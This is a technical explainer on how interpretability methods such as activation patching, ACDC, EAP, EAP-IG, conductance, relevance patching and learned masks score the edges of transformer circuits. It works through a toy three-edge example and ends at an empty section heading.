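# Edge attribution methods for neural network circuits, and what learned subspaces add

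## What is a circuit edge, and what does its score measure?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. One of its main objects of study is the circuit, a small part of a network's computation graph that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. To find a circuit, researchers usually give every connection in the graph a number, its edge score, and keep the connections that score highest, so the circuit they find depends on what the score measures. Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Much of it uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with few enough connections that researchers can test each one, though slowly.

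### The transformer as a graph

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then updates these vectors using several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes every head and MLP as reading from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adding its output vector back to it. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding (the token's initial vector) and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. After the last layer, the model converts this sum into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities.

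The graph follows from this sum. Its nodes are the heads and MLPs, together with the embedding at one end and the logits at the other. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of node $i$ as

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j<i} y_j\Big)$$

where $y_0$ is the embedding, $y_j$ is the output of an earlier node $j$, and $f_i$ is the computation that node $i$ performs. Each term inside the brackets is an edge. The edge from $j$ to $i$ is the contribution of $j$'s output to $i$'s input, and it has no weight or wire of its own. Researchers can single it out only because the stream adds its contents together and does nothing else to them.

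Since all nodes write to the same stream, each node has an edge to every later one, so the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. The usual graph also gives each head separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key together determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, so its graph has 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits, for a total of 32,491. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the same total. Bhaskar and colleagues report 3.88 million edges for CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times larger.

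The standard graph has one node per head for all token positions, so its edges don't show where in the sentence a signal travelled. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each head a separate node at each position and adds edges for the queries, keys and values through which positions interact. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies the construction to networks that process speech.

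### Input pairs and the output metric

An edge's score is defined only for a particular behaviour, which researchers specify with pairs of inputs and a metric on the model's output. Hanna and colleagues use subject-verb agreement as an example. The clean input is "The keys on the cabinet", which should be followed by "are", and the counterfactual input (many papers call it the corrupted input) is "The key on the cabinet", which should be followed by "is". The metric measures how much more strongly the model predicts one verb than the other. One common choice is the logit difference, which is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and the probability difference is the same calculation with probabilities. For their agreement task, Hanna and colleagues subtract the total probability of all verbs with the wrong number from the total for all verbs with the right number. They use probabilities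 because a sum of logits across several acceptable answers isn't meaningful. On this metric, GPT-2 small averages 0.16 on the clean sentences and −0.16 on the counterfactual ones.

The two metrics can give quite different scores for the same internal change. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference, because nodes add vectors to the residual stream and each addition moves the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. A node that adds 2 to a logit may raise that token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can also improve when an intervention merely damages the model. A model running on the counterfactual input strongly favours the wrong answer, so such damage lowers the wrong answer's logit and can be mistaken for progress towards the right one.

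The pair of inputs also limits what an experiment can find. Both agreement sentences are in English, mention a cabinet, and need a verb next. Nodes that handle these shared facts and ignore the subject's number have nearly the same activations on both inputs, so they score close to zero however much the model relies on them. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian version picks out the parts that handle the language. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats the counterfactual input as a large part of the task's definition and fixes one for every example.

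### Patching a node and patching an edge

Activation patching uses such a pair to measure how an activation affects the model's output. The researcher runs the model on the counterfactual input and stores its activations, then runs it on the clean input and replaces one activation with its stored counterpart. The resulting change in the output metric is the effect of the patch.

Node patching overwrites a node's whole output, so every later node receives the altered vector. Edge patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda call path patching, alters the node's term in the input of only one later node. Suppose head A copies the subject's grammatical number to the last position, and a later MLP, B, responds by raising the logit of "are". Node patching will show that A matters, but not whether A acts on the logits directly or through B. Patching the edge from A to B and the edge from A to the logits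 separately can distinguish these two routes.

The baseline value is the activation that replaces the original one. This example uses the counterfactual activation, but researchers also use zero, a mean over many inputs, or a fitted constant. Bhaskar and colleagues substitute a counterfactual activation instead of deleting the term so that the sum stays close to the inputs the node ordinarily receives.

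With these pieces the edge score has a simple definition. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, measure an edge's importance by the absolute change in the metric when that one edge takes its counterfactual activation in an otherwise clean run. Without the absolute value, the score keeps a sign:

$$s(e) = M(\text{clean}) - M(\text{clean, with } e \text{ patched})$$

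Here $M$ is the output metric, and a positive score means that the edge supports the behaviour, though some papers reverse the sign. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 on the clean input and falls to 3.7 when the researcher patches the edge from A to B. The edge then scores 0.3. Researchers average these scores over many input pairs. An exact score requires one extra run of the model per edge, so most methods in use estimate the scores from gradients.

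An edge's score measures the effect of changing that edge while all the others stay clean. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the consequence with two imaginary circuits. In the first, node C needs signals from both A and B, so replacing either one breaks the behaviour, and both get high scores. In the second, C needs only one of the two signals, so replacing either one alone changes nothing, and both score zero even though the model fails when both are replaced. Patching in the other direction, from the clean run into the counterfactual run, finds the second pair but misses the first.

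This kind of redundancy occurs in real models. GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over part of the work when a researcher disables the heads that normally do it. The backup is usually incomplete, so the original heads still get some score, but it understates their contribution. A low score is therefore fairly weak evidence that an edge does nothing.

### Testing a whole circuit

Faithfulness concerns a set of edges at once. The researcher runs the model on the clean input, leaves the circuit's edges alone and gives every other edge its baseline value. Hanna and colleagues write the input of node $v$ in this run as

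$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u$$

where $i_e$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it is not, $z_u$ is the output of node $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ is its output on the counterfactual input. Note that $z_u$ need not equal the output of $u$ in an ordinary clean run. Some of the inputs to $u$ may already carry baseline values, and the changes accumulate through the layers.

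The output metric then goes into a ratio:

$$F = \frac{M(\text{circuit}) - M(\text{counterfactual})}{M(\text{clean}) - M(\text{counterfactual})}$$

In an invented example, a model has a logit difference of 4.0 on the clean input and −2.0 on the counterfactual input, and a circuit reaches 2.8 on the clean input. The circuit's faithfulness is (2.8 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 0.8. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on this metric, and 0 means it does no better than the full model does on the counterfactual input. Values above 1 are possible because a circuit may leave out edges that work against the right answer.

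The ratio puts tasks with different metrics on one scale, but a score of 0.5 does not mean the same thing in every task. In indirect object identification, the model reads that Mary and John visited a shop, and then has to complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Hanna and colleagues report average logit differences of 3.80 on the clean inputs and 0.03 on the counterfactual ones, so a circuit with no preference between the names has a faithfulness of about 0. In the agreement task, the averages are 0.16 and −0.16, so a circuit that recovers "half of the behaviour" can have no preference between right and wrong verbs.

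Researchers decide by convention how much faithfulness is enough. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges that recover at least 85% of the model's performance. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses the same ratio and 85% floor, but also reports circuit size at several higher targets because no single cutoff is standard. Heimersheim and Nanda focus on the trade-off between performance and size, and are more impressed by a circuit that recovers 80% of performance with 1% of the components than by one that recovers 90% with 10%.

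### From scores to a circuit

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical procedure as scoring followed by selection. The simplest selection method sorts the edges and keeps the top *n*, which requires choosing between signed and absolute scores. A signed ranking favours edges that support the behaviour, while an absolute ranking also includes edges that strongly oppose it. In the task with Mary and John, for example, several heads of GPT-2 small lower the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues rank by absolute score to include opposing edges, though they acknowledge that signed scores would give a circuit that performs better. Mueller and colleagues regard the two rankings as serving separate aims, finding what makes the model succeed and finding everything that affects the result.

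Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, compromise by filling a fixed share of the circuit with the edges that have the highest positive scores and the rest by absolute score. They also found that the sign of a score can be unreliable. Across ten samples of data from the Mary-and-John task, 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small received both positive and negative scores.

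Taking the top *n* edges can include one that ends at a node with no selected outgoing edges, so its signal never reaches the output. Hanna and colleagues avoid this with a greedy search that works backwards from the logits. At each step, they add the edge with the highest absolute score among those that end at a node already in the circuit, along with the node where that edge starts. After *n* steps, every node in the circuit has a route to the output, but some may still have no incoming edge. A final pruning step repeatedly removes nodes without incoming or outgoing edges, along with any edges attached to them, until no such nodes are left.

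Pruning can remove much or all of a circuit. In the agreement task, with scores from the simplest gradient estimate, it removed every edge from the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits and cut the 1,000-edge circuit to 807 edges. This didn't happen with the other scoring methods in the comparison, because they gave a high score to one crucial edge, from the embedding to the first MLP.

To test whether a better search could make up for imperfect scores, Nikankin and colleagues used integer linear programming to find the connected set of edges with the highest total score. The resulting circuits had much higher total scores than those from greedy search but were only slightly more faithful, which the researchers take as a sign that the scores differ from the edges' true importance. The redundant pair described earlier illustrates a reason for this, since the sum of effects measured one edge at a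 time need not predict the effect of changing thousands of edges together.

### Coordinates, rotations and subspaces

Every patch so far replaced a whole vector. An activation vector in the residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, measured along axes called the standard basis. The same vector would have different coordinates along other axes. For example, a two-dimensional vector with coordinates 3 and 4 has length 5. If we turn both axes together until the first one points along the vector, its coordinates become 5 and 0, although the vector has not moved. This change of axes is called a rotation, and it keeps the axes perpendicular and preserves all lengths and angles.

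A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions. One direction gives a line, and two give a plane. To patch a subspace, a researcher replaces a vector's coordinates along those directions and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. This is a reason to look beyond the standard basis, since a quantity such as the subject's grammatical number need not lie along one of its axes. They also note that each head works with a comparatively small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so different signals can share the stream without mixing.

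*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) observes that the circuit a researcher finds varies with how the graph is defined, how edges are selected and how faithfulness is measured. For edge scores, three choices remain open: which ranking to trust when methods rank the edges differently, which baseline value should replace an edge's activation, and which coordinates to use for the replacement.

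## How do the methods compute an edge's score?

Most scoring methods are designed to avoid the extra run per edge that exact scores require. Some estimate the exact score from gradients. Others measure a different kind of importance, so two methods can give the same edge different scores even when both computations are correct.

A made-up network with three edges illustrates how the methods differ. Its input is a single number $x$, which is 0 for the counterfactual input and 1 for the clean input. Its output metric $M$ is the sum of one contribution from each edge.

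| Edge | Activation $a$ | Contribution to $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2x$ | $\min(a, 1)$ |
| B | $x^2$ | $\min(a, 0.25)$ |
| C | $x$ | $0.4a$ |

The expression $\min(a, 1)$ means the smaller of $a$ and 1, so A's contribution grows with its activation up to 1 and then stays flat. B's contribution levels off at 0.25, while C's never levels off. On the clean input, A, B and C have activations of 2, 1 and 1 and contribute 1, 0.25 and 0.4, so $M$ is 1.65. On the counterfactual input, the activations, the contributions and $M$ are all 0.

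### Exact patching and ACDC

Exact patching replaces one activation at a time. Setting A's activation to 0 lowers $M$ from 1.65 to 0.65, so A scores 1. The same procedure gives B 0.25 and C 0.4, so the ranking is A, C, B.

The compute required adds up quickly on a real model. Syed and colleagues ran exact patching only on a small model that completes Python documentation, because it took too much compute for their tasks on GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 small, but not on their larger models, which had 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters.

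ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) also patches edges one by one, but it never puts an unimportant edge back. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start with the full graph and work backwards from the output. At each node they try each incoming edge in turn, giving it its counterfactual activation and measuring how far the model's predictions move. Their measure is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If $G$ is the full model and $H$ is what remains of the graph so far, they remove edge $e$ for good when

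$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. The outcome is a circuit and not a list of scores, although repeating the search with higher thresholds gives smaller circuits and so a rough ranking. In the three-edge network, with the drop in $M$ in place of the KL divergence and a threshold of 0.3, ACDC removes B and keeps A and C.

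The order of the tests makes no difference there, because the contributions add. It does matter for a redundant pair of edges, both of which exact patching scores at 0. ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first, since the other still carries the signal, and then has to keep the remaining one. The circuit works either way, but the order determines which of the two edges it contains. Conmy and colleagues test edges from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones, and they report one case in which the order changed their results.

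ACDC needs about one run per edge, and the runs must happen in sequence because each test depends on the outcomes of the earlier ones. Syed and colleagues say the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of nodes. That seems too high, since the published algorithm tests each edge only once, so the growth is roughly quadratic.

### EAP

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the patched runs with a gradient. The gradient of $M$ at some activation gives, for each coordinate, the rate at which $M$ would change if that coordinate moved slightly. Multiplying this rate by the full distance between the clean and the counterfactual activation gives a first-order estimate of the patch's effect. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$,

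$$\hat{s}_{\mathrm{EAP}}(e) = (z_u - z'_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v M(\text{clean})$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and the counterfactual input, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. Hanna and colleagues write the formula with a loss equal to $-M$ and the difference the other way round, which gives the same number.

The input to a receiving node $v$ is a sum, so the same small change to any term changes the input by the same amount. All the edges into $v$ therefore share one gradient, taken with respect to that input. GPT-2 small has 157 sending nodes (the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs) and 445 receiving inputs (three per head, one per MLP and one for the logits). Two forward passes give the 157 output differences, and one backward pass gives all 445 gradients. The 32,491 edge scores are products of these differences and gradients, so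 they require no further passes. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also scores each node by adding up the absolute scores of the edges that touch it.

In the three-edge network, the activation differences are 2 for A, 1 for B and 1 for C. At the clean input, A's activation of 2 and B's activation of 1 both lie on flat parts of their curves, so their gradients are 0. C's gradient is 0.4. EAP therefore scores A at 2 × 0 = 0, B at 1 × 0 = 0 and C at 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, so the edge with the largest true effect ties for the lowest score.

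This failure is called gradient saturation. A quantity has saturated when pushing it a little further changes nothing, even though a large change the other way would have an effect. In a transformer, this can happen in attention. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to its query barely changes the attention pattern, but swapping in the query from the counterfactual input may move the attention to another token. A gradient at the clean input measures only the effect of the small change.

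### EAP-IG over inputs

Hanna and colleagues deal with saturation by taking gradients at several points between the two inputs. The idea comes from integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output. Their method, EAP-IG, keeps EAP's activation difference and averages the gradient over $m$ points:

$$\hat{s}_{\mathrm{IG}}(e) = (z_u - z'_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

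Here $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and the counterfactual input. The model can run on a vector halfway between the embeddings of "keys" and "key", even though no word corresponds to that vector. With $m = 1$ the only point is the clean input, and the formula becomes EAP.

In the three-edge network, the exact integral, with infinitely many points, gives A the correct score of 1. A's activation $2x$ reaches 1 when $x$ is 0.5, so its gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The score is the average gradient, 0.5, times the activation difference of 2. B's activation $x^2$ reaches 0.25 at the same point, so its average gradient is also 0.5. Multiplying by a difference of 1 gives 0.5, twice B's true effect. C's score stays at 0.4, and the ranking becomes A, B, C.

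EAP-IG therefore recovers A but wrongly ranks B above C. B's activation changes slowly at first and faster later, so it covers only a quarter of its range in the first half of the path. A change in B has an effect only within that quarter, but the average still gives the first half of the path a weight of one half.

Using a finite number of points adds some error. With five points, at $x$ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the gradients of A and B are 1 at the first two points and 0 at the rest. A then scores 0.8, and B and C tie at 0.4.

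Hanna and colleagues use five points, which makes EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP. They tried between 2 and 50 points on three tasks, and any number above two gave about equally faithful circuits. This is surprisingly few, since the original work on integrated gradients recommends 20 to 300. One possible reason they suggest is that an accurate integral may not matter much for finding a faithful circuit. Another is that the clean and counterfactual inputs are probably much closer together than a photograph and the black image that image researchers often use as the other end of the path.

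An even simpler method averages only the gradients at the clean and counterfactual inputs. In the three-edge network this gives 1, 0.5 and 0.4, the same as the exact integral. Hanna and colleagues tried it on their six tasks, and EAP-IG did better only on subject-verb agreement.

### Why EAP cannot use KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far a patch moves the model's predictions from its predictions on the clean input. Researchers often want to use it as the metric because it applies to any task and doesn't require a list of right and wrong answers. Exact patching and ACDC can use it without difficulty, since they make a full-sized change and measure the result.

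If the metric is the divergence from the clean run's predictions, EAP gives every edge a score of 0, including edges like C that have not saturated. This happens because EAP takes its gradient in the unpatched clean run, where the divergence is 0. Divergence can't be negative, so 0 is its minimum, and the gradient at a minimum is 0. Syed and colleagues avoid the problem by using metrics such as the logit difference.

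EAP-IG takes all but the last of its $m$ gradients at blended inputs. The predictions there differ from the clean ones, so the divergence is positive and its gradient is generally nonzero. The last point is the clean input, where the gradient is zero and adds nothing to the score.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) ran into a more practical difficulty with the metric on Pythia-160M, a small open model. Rounding turned some of the model's very small probabilities into exact zeros, which made the divergence infinite, so they went back to differences in logits and probabilities.

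### EAP-IG over activations

Blending the inputs moves every activation in the network at once, each along its own curve. Another version of EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues credit to Marks and colleagues, leaves the input clean and blends the output of one node:

$$(z_u - z'_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(\text{clean, with } u \text{ set to } z'_u + \tfrac{k}{m}(z_u - z'_u)\right)$$

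B's activation now moves from 0 to 1 at a constant speed. Its gradient is 1 for the first quarter and 0 afterwards, so its score is 0.25. A's activation moves from 0 to 2 with a gradient of 1 for the first half, so its score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. C again scores 0.4. All three scores match exact patching, because adding up the gradient along the change in activation that the patch makes gives the patch's full effect.

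The match is this clean only because each sending node in the example has a single edge. In a transformer, blending a head's output changes the inputs of all later nodes at once. An edge's score is then its share of the effect of patching the whole node, and this share may differ from the effect of patching that edge alone.

This version also takes more compute. Blending a node in layer 3 changes all the activations in layers 4 and up, so a researcher can blend nodes in the same run only if they operate in parallel. GPT-2 small has 25 such groups (the embedding, twelve layers of heads and twelve MLPs), so five points require 125 runs with gradients instead of five. Hanna and colleagues found the resulting circuits about as faithful as their own. They also tested a shortcut from the AutoCircuit software, which blends all nodes in the same run, so changes in early layers also affect later ones.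 Their input version did better than this shortcut on every task except indirect object identification.

### Conductance

Wu and colleagues keep the cheap path through blended inputs and correct the weights. They borrow conductance, a quantity from earlier work on the importance of single neurons, and call the resulting method conductance-based EAP, or CEAP. It divides the path from the counterfactual to the clean input into $K$ equal steps and multiplies each gradient by the distance that the activation covers during that step. For one coordinate $a$ of an edge's activation,

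$$\hat{s}_{\mathrm{CEAP}}(a) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\left(a^{k+1} - a^{k}\right)$$

where $x^k$ is the input after $k$ steps and $a^k$ is the activation at that point. The edge's score is the sum over its coordinates. EAP-IG uses the same gradients but multiplies every one of them by the same amount, $(a^K - a^0)/K$.

Edge B shows the effect of the change. With five steps the calculation runs as follows.

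| Step in $x$ | B's activation | Distance covered | Gradient at start of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.04 to 0.16 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.16 to 0.36 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.64 to 1 | 0.36 | 0 |

With five steps, equal weights of 0.2 give B a score of 0.6. The actual distances give 0.04 + 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.36, which puts B below C's 0.4. As the steps get smaller, B's two scores approach 0.5 and 0.25. A's activation moves at a constant speed, so both methods give it the same score, 1.2 with five steps and 1 in the limit.

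CEAP needs the same number of gradient runs as EAP-IG at the same step count. Wu and colleagues used 200 steps for both in most of their experiments. The table below lists the scores for the three-edge network, computed with exact integrals. Its last column gives the number of runs each method would need on GPT-2 small, excluding the few that only record activations.

| Method | A | B | C | Ranking | Runs on GPT-2 small |
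|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | A, C, B | 32,491 patched runs |
| EAP | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | C, then A and B tied | 1 gradient run |
| EAP-IG over inputs | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A, B, C | 5 gradient runs (5 points) |
| EAP-IG over activations | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | A, C, B | 125 gradient runs (5 points) |
| CEAP | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | A, C, B | 200 gradient runs (200 steps) |

### The order-preservation theorem

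Wu and colleagues prove that the agreement between conductance and exact patching is no accident in networks of this shape. Suppose the metric is a sum of branches,

$$M(x) = \sum_b f_b\big(y_b(x)\big)$$

where each branch $b$ depends only on its own activation $y_b$. Let $\Delta f_b$ be the change in $f_b$ between the counterfactual and the clean input, which is exactly the effect of patching that branch. A scoring method $I$ has the property of additive order preservation if, for any two branches,

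$$|\Delta f_{b_1}| > |\Delta f_{b_2}| \iff |I(y_{b_1})| > |I(y_{b_2})|$$

Their theorem states that conductance has this property and integrated gradients over inputs lack it.

The proof for conductance starts from the fact that, within a branch, the gradient of $M$ with respect to $y_b$ is the gradient of $f_b$. Adding up that gradient along the path $y_b$ follows gives the value of $f_b$ at the end minus its value at the start, whatever the path. Conductance therefore equals $\Delta f_b$, which is more than the theorem requires. For integrated gradients, one counterexample is enough, and edges B and C already provide one. In the counterexample that Wu and colleagues construct, the true effects are 2/3 and 1, while the scores are 10/9 and 1. (The paper prints 10/3 and 3, having dropped a factor of 1/3 from both, but the ranking is the same.) As with edge B, the activation whose score is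 too high moves fastest where its contribution is flat.

The theorem covers only additive branches. Wu and colleagues argue that this case is still informative because the residual stream is a sum, and a first-order approximation of any function is also a sum. But later heads and MLPs apply nonlinear functions to the stream, and the guarantee doesn't cover those. For example, in a network with $M = ab + 0.7c$ where all three activations equal $x$, patching $a$ or $b$ alone removes the whole product, so the exact scores are 1, 1 and 0.7. Conductance splits the product between $a$ and $b$ and gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, which wrongly ranks $c$ first. EAP happens to give the exact scores in this example.

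The comparison changes when edges are redundant. If $M = \min(a + b, 1)$ and both activations equal $x$, exact patching and EAP give each edge 0, while conductance and EAP-IG over inputs give each edge 0.5. A score of 0.5 is wrong as an estimate of the exact score, but it may be more useful for finding a circuit, because the circuit needs at least one of the two edges.

The difference arises because, if nothing reaches the output except through a given set of edges, the conductance scores of those edges sum to the full change in $M$ between the two inputs. In the three-edge network that sum is 1.65. Exact patching scores generally don't sum to the change in $M$. For $ab + 0.7c$ they sum to 2.7, although $M$ changes by only 1.7. Conductance is better understood as a way of dividing up the change in the output than as a substitute for patching that takes less compute.

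Wu and colleagues mention another gap between the theorem and its use. Once the edges outside a circuit take their counterfactual values, the remaining activations no longer follow the path along which CEAP computed its scores. They offer this as a reason why CEAP's circuits are not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's, although the edges it selects vary less across data samples.

### Relevance patching

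Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps EAP's product but puts something other than a gradient on the right-hand side. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, take the replacement from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that starts from the output and distributes it backwards over the inputs of each layer, with rules meant to keep the total constant. In the sign convention used so far, the score of a node $n$ is

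$$\hat{s}_{\mathrm{RelP}}(n) = (z_n - z'_n)^{\top} \rho_n$$

where $\rho_n$ is the propagation coefficient that the backward pass delivers to that node.

Most of the rules work by treating part of a nonlinear calculation as a constant:

- Layer normalisation divides a vector by its standard deviation, and the rule holds the divisor fixed.
- The GELU function, which many MLPs use, multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The rule holds that number fixed.
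- An attention head averages vectors from several positions, and the rule holds the attention weights fixed.
- Some MLPs multiply two signals together. For a product such as 3 × 2 = 6, gradient times input would credit each factor with 6 and count the result twice, so the rule gives each factor half.

Standard software can apply these rules during an ordinary backward pass, so RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as EAP.

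A similar rule for the three-edge network would write A's contribution $\min(a, 1)$ as $a$ times a factor and hold the factor at its clean value of 1/2. A then scores 2 × 0.5 = 1, even though the curve is flat at A's clean activation. B scores 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 and C scores 0.4, so RelP matches exact patching on all three edges. This match depends on the counterfactual activations being 0. If A's counterfactual activation were 1, patching it would change nothing and EAP would correctly return 0, but RelP would return (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5.

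Rezaei Jafari and colleagues define the score for nodes. One could extend it to edges by using the coefficient at the receiving node's input, as EAP uses the gradient there. But if the attention weights are treated as constants, nothing flows back through the queries and keys that determine them, so every edge into a query or key input would score 0. In GPT-2 small, those make up about two thirds of all edges. Applied unchanged, the attention rule could show what a head copies but not why it attends to particular positions.

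*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes RelP and EAP-IG as the same product with a different backward signal, but their scores correlate only weakly in the paper's experiments. Researchers have proposed several other ways to improve the backward signal. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term to the estimate, and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) learns the estimate's errors from a small number of real patches.

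### Information flow routes

All the methods so far compare a clean run with a counterfactual one. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use a single ordinary run and ask how much of each vector is present in the sum that it enters. Their graph has a node for the residual stream at each token position, before and after every block, and the edges are the vectors that add up to the next state of the stream. If $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, the importance of one vector is its proximity to the sum, divided by the total proximity of all the vectors:

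$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}, \qquad \text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\ 0\big)$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_1$ stands for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. Suppose (3, 2) and (1, −1) add up to (4, 1), which has a norm of 5. The vector (3, 2) is at a distance of 2 from the sum, so its proximity is 5 − 2 = 3. The vector (1, −1) is at a distance of 5, so its proximity is 5 − 5 = 0. The first vector therefore gets all the importance, even though removing the second would change the sum.

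To apply the formula inside attention, Ferrando and Voita split a head's output into one vector per source position, again holding the attention weights and the normalisation fixed. They trace the graph backwards from the stream's final state at the last token. At each node they keep the incoming edges whose importance exceeds a threshold, such as 0.04, and continue from the nodes where those edges start. This took 5 seconds on 50 examples of the indirect object task, while Conmy and colleagues report 8 minutes for ACDC. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a related method, ACC++, which also needs only one forward pass and traces signals through the matrices that determine where each head attends.

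Without a counterfactual input, there is no metric and no task in the ordinary sense, so the routes contain everything that contributed much to the final vector, including heads that help with almost any text. Ferrando and Voita can get closer to a task circuit by extracting routes for a second set of prompts and comparing how often each head appears. In the indirect object task, several heads that appeared in nearly every route dropped out after this comparison. The formula gives no negative values, so an edge that works against the rest of the sum gets a low score or zero. The method could therefore miss the heads in GPT-2 small that lower its performance on this task.

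Ferrando and Voita consider it an advantage not to need a counterfactual, because they think patching results vary with the researcher's choice of prompts. In their example, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier work used a start year ending in 01 as the counterfactual. Ferrando and Voita found the same heads active on both inputs, since the model still has to compare years when the start year ends in 01. With a start year ending in 00, the heads that do the comparing became less important. The example is a better argument for choosing counterfactuals carefully than for doing without them, because a researcher who wants to know how the model compares years has to contrast that with something.

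### Learned masks

Another family of methods trains the circuit directly. Each edge gets a mask value $i_e$, which mixes its current and counterfactual activations by the same formula as in the faithfulness test. In that test $i_e$ was either 0 or 1, but here it can take any value in between, so gradient descent can adjust all the masks together. The training objective rewards predictions close to the full model's and penalizes every edge that stays in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues adapted an early method of this type, Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over heads and MLPs and rounds it to 0 or 1 at the end. Bhaskar and colleagues' method, Edge Pruning, learns a mask value for every edge.

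The masks are trained together, which is an advantage over scoring edges one at a time. If two edges are redundant, the penalty for keeping edges favours dropping one and keeping the other. Training requires many forward and backward passes, and usually has to be repeated for each circuit size.

A mask value is not an estimate of an edge's effect, though. In the three-edge network, suppose the penalty is 0.3 per unit of mask. Lowering A's mask from 1 to 0.5 reduces its activation from 2 to 1, which leaves $M$ unchanged and reduces the penalty by 0.15, so training settles at 0.5. B's mask falls to 0.25 for the same reason. Lowering C's mask would worsen $M$ by 0.4 per unit and reduce the penalty by only 0.3, so it stays at 1. Ranking the edges by mask value gives C, A, B. If the masks could only be 0 or 1, the same penalty would keep A and C and drop B, as ACDC did. Methods of this kind therefore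 need a way to push the masks towards 0 or 1 before rounding.

Uniform gradient sampling gets around the problem with random masks. It learns a probability of inclusion for each edge. In any one training run some edges are fully in, some are fully out, and some have a mask value drawn at random between 0 and 1. The gradients for the random values have a convenient average:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial i_e}\, di_e = M(i_e = 1) - M(i_e = 0)$$

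The right-hand side is the full effect of including the edge instead of leaving it out. For A, B and C it is 1, 0.25 and 0.4, so a penalty of 0.3 raises the probabilities of A and C and lowers that of B. This is the same integral as in EAP-IG over activations, except that the other edges are in or out at random instead of all clean. That changes the result for a redundant pair. If the other member of the pair is out in half the runs, an edge with an exact patching score of 0 has an average effect of half the full signal.

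## How far do the rankings disagree?

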